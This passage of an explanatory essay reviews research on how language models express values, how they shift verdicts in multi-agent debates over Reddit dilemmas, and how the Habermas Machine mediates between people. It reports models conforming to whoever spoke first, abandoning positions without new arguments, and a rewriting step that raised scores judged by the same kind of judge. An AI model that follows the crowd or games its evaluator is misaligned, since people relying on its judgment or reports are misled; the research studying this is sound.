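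The low scores overstate the inconsistency. Rakshit and colleagues count a value as neutral if the advice doesn't mention it, and a few sentences to someone in trouble can hardly take a stance on all ten values. The judge also agreed only moderately well with human readers, so even a perfectly consistent model would score below 1. The researchers found that rewriting the finished advice improved the match more than correcting the reasoning did, but the rewriting program used the same kind of judge that did the scoring, which made it easier to improve the score.

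*Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, September 2026) tests newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.7-Max. It compares ten models' answers to Schwartz's questionnaire with their responses to concrete conflicts, such as whether a government should monitor everyone's data to prevent terrorism. In the conflicts, benevolence and tradition became more important in all ten models, while conformity and power became less important in nine. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a move from ideals to pragmatism, a description that fits the fall in universalism better than the fall in power.

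Zhang and colleagues found that a model expressed a value more strongly when it argued as someone who favoured that value than when it had no role, and less strongly when it argued for the other side. This held for 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value. When they told GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max to treat one value as their supreme principle, that value came first every time, even when it was power or hedonism.

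That looks like complete control, whereas prompts worked poorly in Agent-ValueBench. Putting one value first is easier than following an order of five, but the results may also differ because writing differs from acting. Benevolence is another reason for caution, since it ranked third for GPT-5.2 and second for Qwen3-Max in Zhang and colleagues' written conflicts but was among the lowest of Schwartz's values for the agents in Agent-ValueBench.

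Some values were harder to shift. When Zhang and colleagues prompted the models to criticise each value, all ten turned against six of them, including achievement and tradition, but none turned against self-direction or universalism. But when a prompt demanded an immediate choice and warned that delay would cause a disaster, self-direction tended to lose importance, while security gained importance in all ten models. A model may therefore keep supporting a value when prompted to criticise it, yet give it less weight in an emergency.

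### Debating who is to blame

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, put models with different priorities into the same conversation. From 3,272 posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong, they picked the 1,000 that had divided commenters most. The models could blame the writer, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information.

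GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated in pairs. In each round, both models gave a verdict with reasons, without seeing the other's response for that round. If they disagreed, each read the other's response and answered again, for up to four rounds. The prompt told them to look for the correct verdict and not to change their minds just to reach agreement.

| Pair | Agreed at once | Agreed later | Never agreed | Changed its verdict |
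|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude and GPT | 66.1% | 24.5% | 9.4% | Claude 28.2%, GPT 3.1% |
| Claude and Gemini | 53.0% | 38.5% | 11.5% | Claude 34.1%, Gemini 33.3% |
| GPT and Gemini | 53.6% | 29.0% | 17.4% | GPT 0.6%, Gemini 41.2% |

(The first three figures for Claude and Gemini add up to 103 per cent, so at least one must be wrong.)

The last column gives shares of all 1,000 dilemmas, but a model could change its verdict only if the pair began by disagreeing. In the debates that began with disagreement, Claude changed its verdict about 83 per cent of the time against GPT, and GPT changed its verdict about 9 per cent of the time. Gemini changed its verdict about 89 per cent of the time against GPT, which changed its own in only six debates. When GPT reached agreement with either model, it was mostly because the other model had changed its verdict.

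The models also cited different values. GPT appealed more often to personal autonomy and honest communication, while Claude and Gemini appealed more often to empathy and constructive dialogue. When a debate ended in agreement, the two models' lists of values became 30 to 60 per cent more similar, compared with 6 to 17 per cent when it didn't. Claude and Gemini often adopted GPT's values of personal liberty after changing their verdicts.

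Those values may not have persuaded the models. A model that changes its verdict for any reason has to justify the new one, and the obvious justification is the one its opponent has just given. The measure is also rough. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the values, and its labels overlapped with a human reader's by 0.53, on a scale where 1 means identical lists. For comparison, the values of two models that agreed on a verdict overlapped by about 0.4 to 0.5.

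### Persuasion or speaking order

Sachdeva and van Nuenen then had the models speak in turn, so the second could read the first's verdict before giving its own. Claude and GPT agreed in the first round nearly 90 per cent of the time when Claude spoke first, but only about 40 per cent of the time when GPT did.

When GPT and Claude answered separately, they disagreed on 34 per cent of the dilemmas, and GPT hardly ever changed its verdict after reading Claude's reasons. When GPT read Claude's reasons before answering, the disagreement fell to little more than 10 per cent. Claude's arguments were of the same kind in both cases, so their quality can't explain the difference. The two cases differed in whether GPT had already given a verdict, which is strong evidence that it was conforming.

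To separate these tendencies, Sachdeva and van Nuenen fitted a statistical model to all the debates. It estimates how much the odds of a verdict rise if the same model gave it in the previous round (inertia), and how much they rise for each other model that has already given it in the current round (conformity):

| Model | Inertia | Conformity within a round |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | × 8.31 | × 9.20 |
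| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | × 4.39 | × 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | × 2.76 | × 5.21 |

If GPT starts with a 20 per cent chance of blaming the writer of a post, that chance rises to about 70 per cent when one other model has just blamed the writer, and to about 95 per cent when two have. Claude's chance would barely change. When all three models debated, they reached agreement on nearly every dilemma, but the verdict could depend on the order in which they spoke. When GPT spoke first and Claude last, more than 70 per cent of the verdicts cleared the writer, but this effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

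Prompts had a limited effect on which models changed their verdicts. Telling the models to value agreement as much as correctness made all of them change their verdicts more often, but they didn't agree more often, and GPT remained the least flexible. Telling them to emphasise empathy raised their appeals to it by 20 to 40 per cent but left the course of the debates largely unchanged. A designer could therefore change the values a model cites without changing what the group decides.

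The posts were the ones that had most divided human readers, so there was no accepted answer to check the verdicts against, and these results don't show that debate improved them. Debate has a better record on problems that do have answers. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Du and colleagues that several rounds of debate improved models' mathematical and strategic reasoning. But while a second model can point out an arithmetic mistake, it has no comparable way to show that autonomy matters more than empathy.

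*Hidden Anchors* also reports that groups of language models can reach opinions outside the range they started with. In the classic mathematical accounts of how opinions spread, each person moves towards an average of other people's views. One version averages only views that are close enough, like the method that sorted the Dutch residents into groups. If three people start at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, averaging cannot take any of them below 0.2 or above 0.9. Some families of language models do move outside their starting range, so someone who picked three agents to represent the range of opinion in a town could not be sure that the agents' conclusion would fall within that range.

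The findings on Reddit dilemmas also have limits. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each debate once, and they note that newer models, which reason before answering, may behave differently. DeepSeek-V3.2, which they added later, changed its position as rarely as GPT-4.1 but didn't conform when it spoke second. The reliable lesson is that designers should ask each model for its view separately before the models debate, and vary the speaking order, because otherwise they can't tell whether the models agree or are imitating each other.

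### Mediating between people

The models in these debates spoke for nobody. A different use of language models is to help people who disagree with one another, and the best-known example is the Habermas Machine, which Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced in October 2024. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a German philosopher of public debate. They built it by giving further training to Chinchilla, an earlier DeepMind model. It works in these steps:

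1. Each participant writes an opinion on a question, in their own words.
2. One language model drafts possible statements for the group.
3. Another predicts how much each participant would like each draft, and the machine selects the most promising ones.
4. The participants rank the top four statements.
5. They write criticisms of the result, and the machine revises it.

*AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) points out that the machine infers the table of who would like what, instead of asking people to fill it in. The machine has no list of values, no weights and no ranking, so it avoids the hard problem of putting one person's 0.3 for health on the same scale as another's. But because no part of it represents health or cost, it can't show the father that the group has put health above cost, or let him challenge that decision.

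In a large British study, Tessler and colleagues compared the machine's statements with those of human mediators. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), just over 56 per cent of participants preferred the machine's. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports that its statements also scored higher for quality, clarity, informativeness and fairness, and *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that groups were less divided afterwards. The machine's first statements reflected majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but those it wrote after the criticisms tended to give minority views more weight than their numbers alone would give them.

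These are better measures than agreement between models, because the people whose views were at stake did the judging. But people can like a statement that doesn't settle their dispute. If the household asked for a statement on dinner, all three might endorse "We want meals that are healthy, affordable and enjoyable" and still not know what to order. The high scores for informativeness suggest that the machine mostly avoided such vague statements, though a system that selects for endorsement will always have some tendency to produce them.

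Later critics have questioned the aim of consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes Volpe's (2025) objection that optimising for consensus may conflict with Habermas's idea of deliberation, since he didn't think discussion should be steered towards agreement. Palomo Hernández (2025) argues that choosing the training data, what to optimise and how to combine opinions already builds in a view of what deliberation is for. Fish and colleagues (2025) offer an alternative that produces several statements representing a group's opinions in proportion, much as the Dutch study allowed several agreements instead of one.

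People may also be reluctant to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* reports a study in which 1,850 people in Germany were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. They hadn't seen what such a system produces, so the result reflects their willingness to try it and doesn't contradict the British ratings.

*Habermolt* (May 2026) points out that the Habermas Machine speeds up the mediator's work, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes delegating the deliberation to AI representatives, which would put language models in the same position as the mother's and father's agents arguing over soup. Those agents kept their owners' rankings throughout because a programmer had fixed the rankings. A representative that behaved like GPT-4.1 might stubbornly defend the mother's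 concern for health if it spoke first, but drop it if the father's agent had already asked for soup.
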